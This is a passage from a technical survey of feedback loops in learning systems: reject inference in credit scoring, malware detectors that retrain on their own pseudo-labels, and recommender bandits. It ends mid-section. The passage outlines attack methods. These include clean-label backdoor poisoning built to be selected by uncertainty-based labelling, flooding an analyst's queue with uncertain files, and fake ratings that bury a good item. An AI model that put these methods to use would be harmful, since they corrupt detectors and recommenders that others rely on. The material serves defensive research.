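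Lazy manipulation requires applicants to know the exact threshold. Harris and colleagues extend their results to people who overshoot it by a bounded amount. The lender then learns only from records that exceed the threshold by more than that amount. If people in the invented case overshoot by up to 0.5, the lender should learn only from scores above 6.5. But many lenders keep their rules secret, and an applicant who doesn't know the threshold may exaggerate as much as possible, even when the truth would have been enough. The extension doesn't cover such people, and the lender would train on their altered records as if they were unaltered.

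### Guessing the outcomes of refused applicants

Lenders usually handle the missing outcomes with reject inference, which means guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid and using those guesses to build the model. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) says it is typically the last step in building a scorecard, the model that scores loan applications, but calls its practical benefit questionable. If the lender's decisions depended on something missing from the records, the guesses rest entirely on expert judgement, and nobody can test them.

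A lender may have to guess far more outcomes than it observes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, an American online lender, with 53,367 loans and 337,277 refused applications. Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of the loans, or 16%. Without further assumptions, the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 2% to 89%. The records also differ between the two groups, since LendingClub recorded the amount that refused applicants requested, but its credit department may have reduced the amount recorded for borrowers.

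A smaller German data set shows why correcting for refused applicants may not help. The bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) repeats a 2013 analysis that made this correction, and concludes that the data can't determine the quantity the correction was meant to supply. The criticism is somewhat more credible because it comes from one of the people who wrote the 2013 analysis.

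Other lenders' records can replace some of the guesswork about whether refused applicants would have repaid. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) checked whether refused mortgage applicants had fallen behind on any other credit 24 months after applying, using records that covered nearly all of them. They had higher default rates than approved applicants. This evidence doesn't depend on the mortgage lender's own model, but someone who fell behind on a credit card might still have paid a mortgage.

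### A test on loans approved at random

To test whether reject inference works, a researcher needs data on refused applicants who got loans anyway. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes the usual substitutes, such as synthetic data or an artificially stricter threshold that treats some real borrowers as refused. It also proposes a "kickout" measure, which gives a new model a higher score for replacing known bad loans with refused applicants. The measure treats the swap as neutral if the refused applicant would also have defaulted. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* presents a more recent method and reports a trade-off between AUC and a version of kickout, so which method performs best can depend on the measure used.

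The best recent test is *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), which used data on microloans that the company Monedo made in Spain. The data included 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 refused ones, and 1,967 that Monedo had approved at random. The paper counted a loan as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Of the loans to ordinary accepted applicants, 39% were bad, compared with 66% in the random sample.

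Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, which, together with these two rates, implies that about 73% to 84% of those it refused would have been bad. The data set has more than two accepted applications for every refused one. The random sample can't have the same mix, because that would imply a bad rate above 100% among the refused.

Kozodoi and colleagues trained scorecards in different ways and tested them all on the random sample. The table gives each scorecard's AUC and the share of bad loans among the applicants it would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

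| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Count all of them as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them good or bad by a cutoff on the predicted score | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Model the acceptance decision too (Heckman's method) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Label them at random, using an assumed default rate for each score band | 0.804 | 24.0% |
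| Ignore them, but reweight the accepted applicants | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Counting every refused applicant as bad performed worst, which fits what Pombal and colleagues found when they simulated the same practice for fraud. Most of the other established methods hardly changed the result. The new method, bias-aware self-learning, would avoid about 18 more bad loans per 1,000 granted than ignoring refused applicants would.

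The method limits how many refused applicants it labels. It first excludes those who look very unlike the accepted applicants, because a model trained on accepted applicants is unreliable for them, and those who look almost identical, because they add little information. A simple model then labels only the remaining cases it is most confident about, adding more bad cases than good ones. A stronger model is trained on the enlarged data. The initial exclusions produced most of the improvement. In simulations, the method recovered only about a quarter of the performance lost to selection bias.

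Refused applicants were more useful for judging a scorecard than for training it. Kozodoi and colleagues took each refused applicant's default probability from an earlier score, drew an outcome at random with that probability, and measured the scorecard's performance on accepted and refused applicants together. They repeated this many times and averaged the results. The typical error in the estimated AUC was 0.011, compared with 0.123 when they used accepted applicants alone.

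For an average loan of $375, they estimate that better evaluation adds $29.27 of profit and better training adds $2.97, if lenders lose half of what borrowers owe after a default. The first figure is doubtful because they also say that better evaluation adds at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on such a loan. With either figure, better evaluation adds several times as much profit as better training.

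The test can't show how applicants would respond to a new scorecard, because they applied under the old one. Reject inference also doesn't account for altered records. In the invented case, the lender that learned from everyone at the bar estimated the break-even score at 5.5. If it used that estimate to label refused applicants, it would mark people with true scores just above 5 as bad and then train on those labels.

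### Approving some refused applicants

The damage can build up over repeated retraining. In *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) found that accuracy fell slightly when loan models kept learning from a sample of survivors. *The price of a weak shadow variable* reports a later finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) that reject inference can raise accuracy in such a cycle while recall collapses. They suggest deliberately approving a fraction of refused applicants, like the audit samples used for payments. In experiments on three real data sets, approving 2% to 5% was enough to diagnose how serious the feedback loop was, at what they call near-zero cost. Accuracy was highest when the lender approved none of these applicants, but approving some improved the quality of its refusals.

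The cost of approving some refused applicants at random depends on the share of bad loans and on how much each loan earns or loses. Under the assumptions of Kozodoi and colleagues, a good loan earns about $65 and a bad one loses about $155. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, 66% of them bad, and accepts 3,000, of whom 22% are bad. It earns about $50,000 on those loans. Of the 7,000 applicants it refuses, 85% are bad, so approving a random 2% of them would cost about $17,000, or a third of the profit. The cost would be much lower for a lender with safer applicants.

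Random approvals have another advantage if applicants behave as Harris and colleagues assume. People who can't reach the bar don't alter their records, so by approving some of them the lender sees outcomes it would otherwise never observe, matched to accurate records. It no longer has to assume that a line fitted above the bar continues below it. If applicants don't know where the bar is, however, even those far below it may exaggerate, and the lender would then be matching outcomes to inaccurate records.

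## Malware detectors retrained on labels they helped to choose

A security company can establish what almost any file does if someone takes the time to analyse it, whereas a lender can't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An analyst can read the code or run the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. But sandboxes have long queues, and analysts are even scarcer. Attackers also keep rewriting their malware (malicious software) to escape detection.

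Researchers have therefore tried two cheaper ways to update detectors. The first uses the detector's confident predictions as pseudo-labels. The second has an analyst label a few files that the detector is unsure about. In both cases the detector influences which files it later trains on, so malware authors can influence the choice too.

### How a confident error spreads

A detector that learns from pseudo-labels usually trains only on predictions above a confidence threshold, because confident predictions are more often right. When one of them is wrong, it enters the training set as a correct label. The next version is then more confident about files of that kind and starts to misjudge similar ones. Researchers call this self-poisoning, since it can happen without an attacker. The bank in the simulation by Pombal and colleagues had the same problem when it recorded every flagged application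 as fraud.

Suppose a detector gives each file a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and sets its threshold halfway between the average scores of harmless and malicious training files. It is first trained on 100 harmless files that score 2 and 100 malicious files that score 8. Malware authors then release 100 files that score 4.4, followed by 100 that score 5.3.

| Version | Added to the training set as harmless | Threshold | Malware scoring 4.4 | Malware scoring 5.3 |
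|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 5.0 | missed by 0.6 | caught |
| 2 | 100 malicious files scoring 4.4 | 5.6 | missed by 1.2 | missed by 0.3 |
| 3 | 100 malicious files scoring 5.3 | 5.95 | missed by 1.55 | missed by 0.65 |

If an analyst had labelled the first 100 new files correctly, the threshold would have dropped to 4.1, and the detector would have caught both kinds. Retraining only on files that score at least 0.5 away from the threshold would exclude the files scoring 5.3 and stop the threshold at 5.6. But it would still include the files scoring 4.4, which caused the first rise in the threshold.

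### DroidEvolver and its failure

*DroidEvolver* (2019), by Ke Xu and co-authors, describes an Android malware detector that updates itself without new labels or human involvement. It kept a pool of five linear classifiers and took a weighted vote on each app. When one classifier drifted from the rest, the system retrained it, treating the vote as the correct answer. This helps as long as the vote is usually right. But if a new kind of malware fools most of the pool, the update trains the classifiers that still recognised it to label it benign.

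Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues re-examined DroidEvolver two years later in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*. According to the summary in *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), DroidEvolver's performance collapsed suddenly through self-poisoning once the tests no longer had biases such as an unrealistic share of malware. Kan and colleagues proposed an improved version, DroidEvolver++, but it also deteriorated rapidly after a short period of relying on pseudo-labels alone.

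The share of malware among the apps affects what fraction of the malware pseudo-labels are wrong. Suppose a detector flags 90% of malware and 5% of harmless apps. If half of 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 450 malicious apps and 25 harmless ones, so 95% of its malware labels are correct. If only 100 are malicious, it flags 90 malicious apps and 45 harmless ones, so a third of its malware labels are wrong. The detector therefore retrains on much less reliable malware labels in the second case, even though its detection rates are the same.

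### MORPH and the two kinds of pseudo-label

*MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024) used a neural network instead of linear classifiers and set different standards for "malware" and "harmless" pseudo-labels. Malware authors try to make their files look harmless, but developers of harmless software have no reason to make theirs look malicious. A low-confidence "malware" label is therefore more likely to be right than a low-confidence "harmless" one.

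Each month, MORPH randomly selects files to which the network assigns a malware probability above 60%. It adds an equal number of files classified as harmless, choosing those with the highest probability of being harmless. Random selection includes malware classifications with lower probabilities, which often involve the new variants that are most useful for training. MORPH also continues to train on the original files with true labels, in equal numbers with the pseudo-labelled ones, which limits how much wrong pseudo-labels can degrade the network.

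The tests used Android apps and Windows programs, each with almost two years of later files. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Updating raised MORPH's average F1 by 4.07% on the Android apps and 0.83% on the Windows programs. In the comparison with DroidEvolver++, MORPH scored 53.8% and DroidEvolver++ scored 23.3%. Most of that gap probably comes from MORPH's neural network, not from better pseudo-labels, because the network did far better than DroidEvolver++ even without updates. Updating still affected the two systems differently, since it lowered DroidEvolver++'s F1 by 2.65%. Alam and colleagues saw a slight self-poisoning effect in MORPH too, but only towards the end of the Android test.

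MORPH can learn a new family of malware only if its network already detects some members of that family. If the network classifies all of them as harmless, the family never enters the training set as malware, and more unlabelled files won't help. With a network trained on only five families of Windows malware, updating raised F1 by 36.6%, but false alarms also increased, especially in later months. The pseudo-labels extended the network's malware detection to related families, and sometimes to harmless programs.

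### ADAPT on five data sets

ADAPT also accepts malware labels more readily than harmless ones, but it lets both thresholds move. Each month it calculates, separately for each class,

new threshold = λ · average confidence in this month's verdicts + (1 − λ) · base threshold,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the base threshold for malware is 0.70. If the detector's average confidence in its malware verdicts is 0.90, the threshold is 0.80. If new variants lower that average to 0.76, the threshold falls to 0.73. This keeps unfamiliar malware in the training set, but the detector also accepts weaker evidence just when it is becoming less reliable.

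ADAPT takes two further steps to prevent overconfidence. It makes altered copies of training files by replacing some of their features with those of other files in the same class, and keeps a copy only if the current detector still gives it the same label. It also blends pairs of files and their labels, a technique called mixup. If the detector is a neural network, a blend of 70% malware and 30% harmless file is labelled 0.7 malware.

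Alam and colleagues tested ADAPT with a neural network and two methods that combine decision trees (random forests and XGBoost). The table shows the model that did best with ADAPT on each data set. The last column gives the share of malware that model still missed.

| Data set (test period) | Model | F1, never updated | F1 with ADAPT | F1, retrained on true labels | Missed with ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
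| Drebin, Android (18 months) | XGBoost | 44.9% | 57.1% | 68.3% | 56.6% |
| APIGraph, Android (5½ years) | neural network | 57.0% | 76.8% | 89.0% | 29.4% |
| BODMAS, Windows (6 months) | XGBoost | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.6% |
| EMBER, Windows (11 months) | XGBoost | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.1% | 8.7% |
| PDF files (6 weeks) | random forest | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 1.3% |

On the Windows and PDF data, even a detector without updates did well, so updating could add little. ADAPT scored higher than retraining on true labels in two of these cases, probably because the true-label version did not use the altered copies or mixup. The true-label results are therefore not a strict upper limit.

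The Android data are a harder test. Applying the error rates to the whole Drebin test set suggests that ADAPT reduced missed malicious apps from about 540 to 465 out of 822, and false alarms from about 130 to 50 among 20,000 harmless apps. The detector's warnings thus became much more reliable, but it still missed more than half of the malware.

ADAPT's best version gained about 10 points on APIGraph, rather than 20, when compared with the best detector without updates (XGBoost, with an F1 of 66.5%). MORSE, an earlier method for learning from noisy labels, reached 75.3%, only 1.5 points below ADAPT.

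### How much self-poisoning remains

APIGraph covers the longest period, so errors have the most time to accumulate. ADAPT rarely labelled malware as harmless on this dataset, because a harmless label required a base confidence of at least 0.96. It more often labelled harmless software as malware, since a malware label required a base confidence of only 0.63 to 0.70. These errors grew over time, especially after four years.

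XGBoost's false-alarm rate on APIGraph rose from 0.97% without updates to 2.26% with ADAPT, while the share of malware it missed fell from 42.7% to 22.2%. Across the test set, it caught roughly 2,850 more malicious apps and raised roughly 2,250 more false alarms. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged apps. If an app store removes them automatically, the extra false alarms do serious harm to legitimate developers. The effect also depends on the model, since the neural network's false alarms fell despite many wrong pseudo-labels.

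Keeping the original true labels in the training data does much to limit the errors. When XGBoost learned only from pseudo-labels after its first training, its average F1 on APIGraph over the longer period fell to 61.2%, below the 66.5% it achieved without any updates. For the first 18 months, this version was slightly ahead of the model without updates, so an operator who evaluated it after a year could have concluded that the updates were working.

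Another self-training method in the comparison, an adaptive random forest that learned from its own labels, ended up flagging 92% of the harmless files in EMBER. Its F1 score was 69.7%, barely above the score of about 69% that it would have got by flagging every file, because slightly more than half of the files were malicious. On the PDF files, the same method made the opposite error and missed 80% of the malware.

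None of these tests included an attacker who exploited the pseudo-labels. Alam and colleagues call defence against targeted poisoning an open challenge. Because ADAPT has a low threshold for labelling apps as malware, an attacker could submit harmless apps that look mildly suspicious, let ADAPT label them as malware, and so cause false alarms for a competitor's similar apps. The theory behind ADAPT also assumes that files change gradually from month to month and that the share of malware stays constant. Malware authors can break both assumptions by releasing many copies of a very different program at once.

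Li and Bertino (2025), in *LFreeDA*, point to another limitation of recent self-training methods. The model that assigns the pseudo-labels has not trained on the unlabelled files, although they contain information that might help it. Training on them could improve the initial labels, but a detector still needs outside evidence to discover that a confident label is wrong.

### When an old verdict comes back as a label

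MORPH and ADAPT keep true labels and pseudo-labels apart, but that separation is easily lost when labels pass between systems. A company might train on verdicts from a shared database without knowing that some came from an earlier version of its own detector. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) works out how much damage this can do in the worst case.

One model of this problem is a game with many rounds. In each round the learner announces its current rule, and an adversary then picks a file and gives it a label. The label is either the true one or a replay, which is the prediction some earlier version of the learner made for that file. The learner isn't told which it has received. A wrong prediction counts as a mistake only if the adversary showed the true label. Unlike the apple-tasting learner for spam, this learner sees a label in every round, but it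 can't always trust that label.

In the simplest case, files have suspicion scores from 1 to N. Files at or above some unknown cutoff are malware, and the rest are harmless. There may also be no malware, so there are N + 1 possible rules. If all the labels are true, a learner can put its cutoff in the middle of the remaining possibilities. The number of mistakes then grows only like log N, as with the halving learner of Shao and colleagues. It is at most four for N = 15 and about ten for N = 1,000.

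Replays defeat this method. With N = 15, suppose the first version flags every score from 8 upwards, and the adversary labels a file with a score of 8 as harmless. No earlier version exists, so the label must be true, and the cutoff must be above 8. The second version therefore flags scores from 12 upwards. Now consider a file with a score of 10:

| | Verdict on score 10 |
|---|---|
| Version 1 (flags 8 and above) | malware |
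| Version 2 (flags 12 and above) | harmless |
| Truth, if the cutoff is 9 or 10 | malware |
| Truth, if the cutoff is 11 or higher, or there is no malware | harmless |

Once both versions are in the past, either label for this file could be a replay, so the learner can't infer the true label from either one. Dmitriev and colleagues call such files a trap region. The adversary can keep presenting the same file and give it the opposite label to the one the learner predicts each time. The true label can then be whichever one the adversary gave more often. In that case, after 1,000 rounds the learner has made at least 500 mistakes and still doesn't know which label is correct.

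A label for another file could settle the matter. If the adversary labelled a file with a score of 12 as harmless, for instance, the label couldn't be a replay, because both versions had flagged that score. The cutoff would then have to be above 12, so a score of 10 would be harmless. But the adversary chooses the files and has no reason to present one with that score.

### A learner that never contradicts itself

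Dmitriev and colleagues show that a very cautious learner can avoid the trap. It starts by treating every file as harmless and changes its rule only when it learns that a file it considers harmless has been labeled malware. It then lowers its cutoff only to that file's score.

The cutoff only moves down, so every earlier version also considered a file below it harmless. A malware label for such a file therefore can't be a replay and must be true. The learner flags only scores at or above one that it knows to be malicious, so a harmless label for a file above the cutoff must be a replay, and the learner ignores it. Past versions may disagree about a file, but only after the learner has reliable evidence that the file is malware, so the disagreement never creates a trap.

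This caution can lead to many more mistakes. Each mistake lowers the cutoff by at least one score, so the learner can make at most N. An adversary can force all N by presenting truly malicious files with scores of N, N − 1 and so on down to 1. For N = 1,000, that means 1,000 mistakes instead of about ten. No other learner can do much better, because an adversary with enough rounds can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to N.

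The result is better if the adversary controls only the labels and files arrive at random from a fixed population. The cautious learner then makes a mistake only when a malicious file scores lower than every malicious file it has learned from. Its worst case is when all files are malicious and the adversary labels every one correctly. Even then, the chance that the t-th file has the lowest score so far is at most 1/t, which adds up to about 14 expected mistakes over a million files. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the adversary's choice of files, but malware authors do choose which files they release.

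Real detectors use many features, which makes a cautious learner err more often even when no adversary chooses the files. Dmitriev and colleagues extend the cautious rule to the case where malware occupies a convex region, a shape without dents or holes. The learner then flags only files inside the smallest convex region that contains all the malware it knows about. With d features and T random files, the expected number of mistakes can grow like T^((d−1)/(d+1)) if d is at least 2. Ignoring constants, that is 100 mistakes in a million files with two features and about 81,000 with ten.

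For some families of rules, a learner that must always use a rule from the family can't avoid the trap. One example is a detector that flags files in exactly two separate ranges of scores. After enough true malware labels, its two ranges must cover gaps between known cases, so it flags some scores without evidence. An adversary can then force mistakes at a steady rate forever. The cautious learner avoids this by flagging only the scores known to be malicious, even though no rule in the family does that.

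The cautious rule and ADAPT thus treat malware labels in opposite ways. ADAPT accepts malware verdicts made with fairly low confidence to keep up with new variants, while the cautious learner broadens what it classifies as malware only on evidence that it could not have produced itself. The theory covers an adversary who can replay any past verdict at will, so ADAPT's approach may well work better against ordinary changes in malware. But an operator who can't tell the detector's old verdicts from independent ones has good reason to be cautious.

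Recording where each label came from takes much less work. As Dmitriev and colleagues note, a learner that could recognise replays could ignore them and would be back in the classical setting. A company can track its own pseudo-labels by storing the model version with each one. Labels bought from others are harder to trace, because the sellers may not know where they came from. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest studying data with a small, audited share of true labels, but leave that case open.

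### Choosing files for the analyst

An analyst's label is worth far more than a pseudo-label, but a company can afford only a few. An acquisition function is the rule that picks which unlabelled files to send to analysts. Most of these rules favour files that the detector is unsure about, as Sculley's did for spam. According to Wang, Ghoshdastidar and Kinder, researchers in recent work on Android malware commonly pick files near the decision boundary.

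Three widely used acquisition functions measure uncertainty in different ways. If pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, they choose the files with

- the highest entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is largest when all classes are equally likely;
- the smallest margin, the difference between the two highest probabilities;
- the least confidence, meaning the lowest top probability.

With only two classes, malware and harmless, all three give a file the highest priority when its probability of being malware is 50%, and lower priority the further that probability is from 50%. They therefore rank the files identically.

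The ADAPT experiments show how valuable the choice of which files to label can be. XGBoost received 50 true labels a month, for files chosen either at random or by the model's uncertainty about them.

| Labels and method | F1, Drebin | Malware missed, Drebin | F1, APIGraph | Malware missed, APIGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random files | 62.5% | 47.7% | 79.2% | 24.2% |
| 50 most uncertain files | 81.3% | 29.0% | 88.7% | 15.8% |
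| 50 most uncertain files, plus ADAPT | 81.7% | 27.8% | 89.4% | 9.6% |

These figures shouldn't be compared with those in the earlier table. Using the 50 uncertain files appears to work better here than retraining XGBoost on all the true labels did there, so the two tests must have differed in other ways. Within this table, the choice of files mattered much more than the pseudo-labels. ADAPT still considerably reduced the share of missed malware on APIGraph, but it more than doubled the false-alarm rate, from 0.36% to 0.79%.

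Analysts can also interrupt self-poisoning. Alam and colleagues had MORPH alternate monthly between 100 analyst labels and pseudo-labels. They found that it performed about as well as a detector that received analyst labels every month, with half the work for analysts.

But Sculley's warning about confidently wrong spam filters also applies here. In the invented example, malware scoring 4.4 was 0.6 away from the threshold before the detector trained on its own mistake and 1.2 away afterwards, so an analyst who receives only the files nearest the threshold becomes less likely to see it. The combined version of ADAPT trains on files that an analyst labels because the detector's confidence is very low, and on files that the detector labels itself because its confidence is high enough. It leaves out the files in between, and weighting can't make up for their absence.

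### Poisoned examples designed for selection

*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker can exploit an acquisition function. The study used a backdoor, a hidden weakness that makes a model misclassify any input containing a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs. The attack uses clean labels, meaning that the annotator labels every poisoned example correctly. It works because the model learns to associate the trigger with the class in which it keeps appearing.

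A backdoor attack works only if the poisoned examples get into the training set. The attacker starts with examples of the target class that the current model is uncertain about, adds the trigger, and adjusts them to make the model even less certain. The acquisition function, which favours uncertain examples, then tends to pick them for labelling. The attacker needs full access to the model to measure its uncertainty, but doesn't need to control the annotators or the original training data.

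The experiments used images rather than malware, from three data sets with ten classes each: clothing (Fashion-MNIST), animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), and house numbers (SVHN). The attacker poisoned 0.5% or 1% of a pool of new images. Over ten rounds, the acquisition function chose 10% of the pool for labelling, and the model trained on the labelled images.

With 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 pool poisoned, random selection picked about 9% of the poisoned images over all ten rounds, as expected. Selection by entropy picked 29% of them before the attacker adjusted the images to make the model more uncertain, and 89% afterwards. After that adjustment, poisoned images made up about 4.5% of the newly labelled data, nine times their share of the pool.

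The next table shows the share of test images with the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class. The results are for the more effective of two triggers and the most strongly adjusted images.

| Data set | Share poisoned | Random selection | Entropy | Margin | Least confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 16% | 44% | 30% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 20% | 48% | 38% | 52% |
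| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5% | 18% | 29% | 22% | 34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1% | 22% | 34% | 27% | 35% |
| SVHN | 0.5% | 65% | 93% | 77% | 88% |
| SVHN | 1% | 84% | 94% | 91% | 94% |

The success rates of up to 94% that Zhi and colleagues emphasise come from SVHN, where the attack often worked even with random selection. CIFAR-10 shows the acquisition function's effect more clearly, since the attack succeeded almost three times as often there with entropy as with random selection. The other trigger was much weaker, and its success rate never exceeded 35% on any data set when the acquisition function chose the images. Accuracy on normal images hardly changed in any test, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

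Zhi and colleagues also tested the attack without access to the model, by designing the poisoned images for a different one. The selection and success rates fell to about the level of random selection, because which images are uncertain differs from model to model. Keeping the model secret is therefore a useful defence against this method. But a company that installs its detector on customers' computers can't rely on secrecy, and the SVHN results show that an attack may succeed even at the level of random selection.

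It is unknown how well the attack would work on malware. An attacker who alters a program has to keep it working, which restricts the possible changes more than in a picture. But malware authors can add function calls that serve no purpose, so a hidden trigger is plausible. The experiments used stored labels instead of human annotators, so they didn't test whether a person would notice the trigger. Selection by margin resisted the attack better than the other two rules, but that advantage may not carry over to malware detection, because with only two classes all three rules would pick the same files.

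### Randomising the selection

Attackers can exploit a predictable acquisition function without a backdoor. If analysts label the 50 files with the most uncertain predictions each month, an attacker can fill all 50 places by submitting harmless files whose predictions are extremely uncertain. The labels will all be correct, but the detector will learn nothing about that month's new malware.

Random selection would largely prevent this. The Drebin test set contains about 1,160 apps a month, so 50 extra files would take up only about two of 50 randomly selected places. Random selection would also limit the backdoor, because poisoned files would make up about the same share of the labelled data as of the pool. But it wouldn't remove them, and an attacker who submitted twice as many files would get about twice as many selected.

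In the XGBoost tests, random selection lowered F1 by 19 points on Drebin and by almost 10 on APIGraph compared with selection by uncertainty. One reason is that malware is rare. About 4% of the apps in the Drebin test set were malicious, so a random sample of 50 would contain about two. A company that switched entirely to random selection would accept a large and certain drop in F1 to guard against an attack that nobody in these studies has demonstrated on malware.

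As a compromise, Zhi and colleagues suggest randomising or combining several acquisition functions, but they didn't test this. In malware detection, combining entropy, margin and least confidence would achieve nothing, because all three select the same files. A company would have to add a different kind of function, such as one that selects files unlike those already labelled.

Choosing at random among uncertain files seems more promising. If the company drew its 50 files at random from the 500 most uncertain ones, an attacker's 50 files would take up about five places instead of all 50. To fill half the places, the attacker would need 250 files in the top 500. The analyst would still see mostly informative files, though nobody has measured how much this would reduce accuracy on malware. A limit per submitter, like the limit per account for payments, would make flooding harder.

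The company would also need to check a few files drawn from outside the 500, including some that the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence, because only these can reveal the confident errors that cause self-poisoning. If 2% of the files that the detector passed were malicious, checking ten of those files a month would give the company a 91% chance of finding at least one malicious file within a year. It would need to check far more to estimate the rate with any precision or to notice a new malware family quickly.

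## Recommenders that learn only from what they show

Nobody can look up how viewers would have reacted to a video they never saw, whereas an analyst can examine any file. Unlike a spam filter or a bank, a recommender also has items that compete for places in the feed. Each place goes to one video, so the recommender learns nothing about the others by showing it.

The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. Each item is an "arm" with an unknown average reward, such as the share of viewers who like it. In every round the learner shows one item and sees only the reaction to that item. Researchers call this bandit feedback.

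### The greedy learner and the uncertainty bonus

A greedy learner always shows the item with the highest average so far. An upper confidence bound (UCB) learner adds a bonus for uncertainty and shows the item with the highest value of

average + 3σ · √(ln t / N),

where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of ratings the item has, and σ measures how noisy the ratings are (0.5 is a safe value for ratings of 0 or 1). The constant 3 varies between versions. Like the allowance in the spam filter of Cavallanti and colleagues, the bonus shrinks with each new rating and slowly grows while there are none.

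Suppose 60% of viewers like one item and 50% like its rival, and a greedy learner starts with one rating of each. There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the better item's first viewer dislikes it and the rival's first viewer likes it. The better item then has an average of 0, and the rival's average can never fall that low because it already has one like. The learner therefore shows the rival forever, even without an attacker. UCB would soon try the better item again.

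*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) works out exactly when this happens. The greedy learner succeeds if the problem is "self-identifiable", which roughly means that learning a worse item's true average is enough to reveal that it isn't the best. For example, if the learner is told that the best item scores 0.6, it can rule out an item whose average settles at 0.5. If the problem isn't self-identifiable, the learner has some chance of getting stuck permanently, and its regret grows in proportion to time. People can get stuck in the same way without a recommender. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that customers who read all earlier reviews and choose what looks best can fail to discover the better option.

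Greedy learning isn't always bad. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes settings with many arms where a greedy algorithm's regret grows more slowly than time. This matters for a video platform because a viewer needs only some good videos, not the best one. But creators whose good videos are never discovered are worse off.

### A loop on a real video platform

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. In the spring of 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week, it slightly raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these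 users with 100,000 others.

The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. While it ran, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher, but the increase in total use had disappeared after about six weeks. Users who never opened the app at night showed no effect, which suggests that the boost affected only the users it was meant to affect.

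Luo and colleagues explain the result by what they call self-censoring feedback. If a recommender underestimates a user's interest in celebrities, it rarely shows celebrity videos and so gets few reactions that could correct the estimate. The boost forced it to show one. It then learned from the reaction and changed the feed. Over the following eight weeks, some categories took up a larger share of recommendations than in the control group, and others a smaller one:

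| Category | Relative change in share of recommendations |
|---|---|
| Games | +3.9% |
| Anime | +2.5% |
| Celebrity entertainment | +0.6% |
| Cars | −1.8% |
| Books | −2.4% |

Random assignment makes the effect on usage credible, but the explanation is less certain. Celebrity entertainment gained much less than games, even though the boost promoted celebrities. Luo and colleagues reply that categories sharing an audience with celebrity videos generally gained most. The campaign may instead have kept people up later, and the recommender learned what people watch at night. The effect is also surprisingly large. The boost caused only about 16% of treated users to see a reminder, so if those users account for the whole effect, one short video raised their late-night use by 93%.

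The experiment randomised who got the boost, but not whether the recommender learned from their reactions. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested the learning step more directly on a short-video platform with billions of users. The researchers trained one model only on records from a system that deliberately showed items whose appeal was uncertain, and another only on records from the ordinary system. Both models then served users without deliberate exploration. By the platform's own measure, users of the first model were more satisfied, and the gap grew over three months. The items a recommender had shown therefore affected how well its successor worked.

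Simulation results are less consistent about how these loops affect users' tastes. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), the loop made users' behaviour more alike and left them worse off. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) shows that the increase in similarity depends on how it is measured. Under another reasonable measure, some recommenders made users less alike than an ideal recommender would. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchases and found that individuals bought a wider range of products while total demand became concentrated on fewer products.

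### Ten fake ratings

In a hypothetical example, the better item has ten real ratings that average 0.6, and its rival has ten that average 0.5. An attacker adds ten ratings of zero to the better item, and its average falls to 0.3.

The greedy learner switches to the rival. The better item would need 40 more real ratings averaging 0.6 to bring its average back up to 0.5, but it gets none because the learner no longer shows it. As long as the rival's average stays above 0.3, the learner never switches back. Three zeros would have been enough to cause the switch, since they lower the better item's average to 0.46.

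UCB also switches to the rival at first, but the rival's bonus shrinks as it collects ratings. If the rival's average stays at 0.5, UCB returns to the better item after showing the rival 31 times. The better item then collects real ratings again, and the two averages are equal after about 90 rounds in total. The attacker has to add more zeros to keep the better item hidden.

Fake ratings weaken this protection because the recommender counts them as evidence. Each one lowers the item's average and, by increasing N, shrinks the bonus that would bring the item back. A larger batch can therefore hide the item for a very long time.

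### How the price of the attack grows

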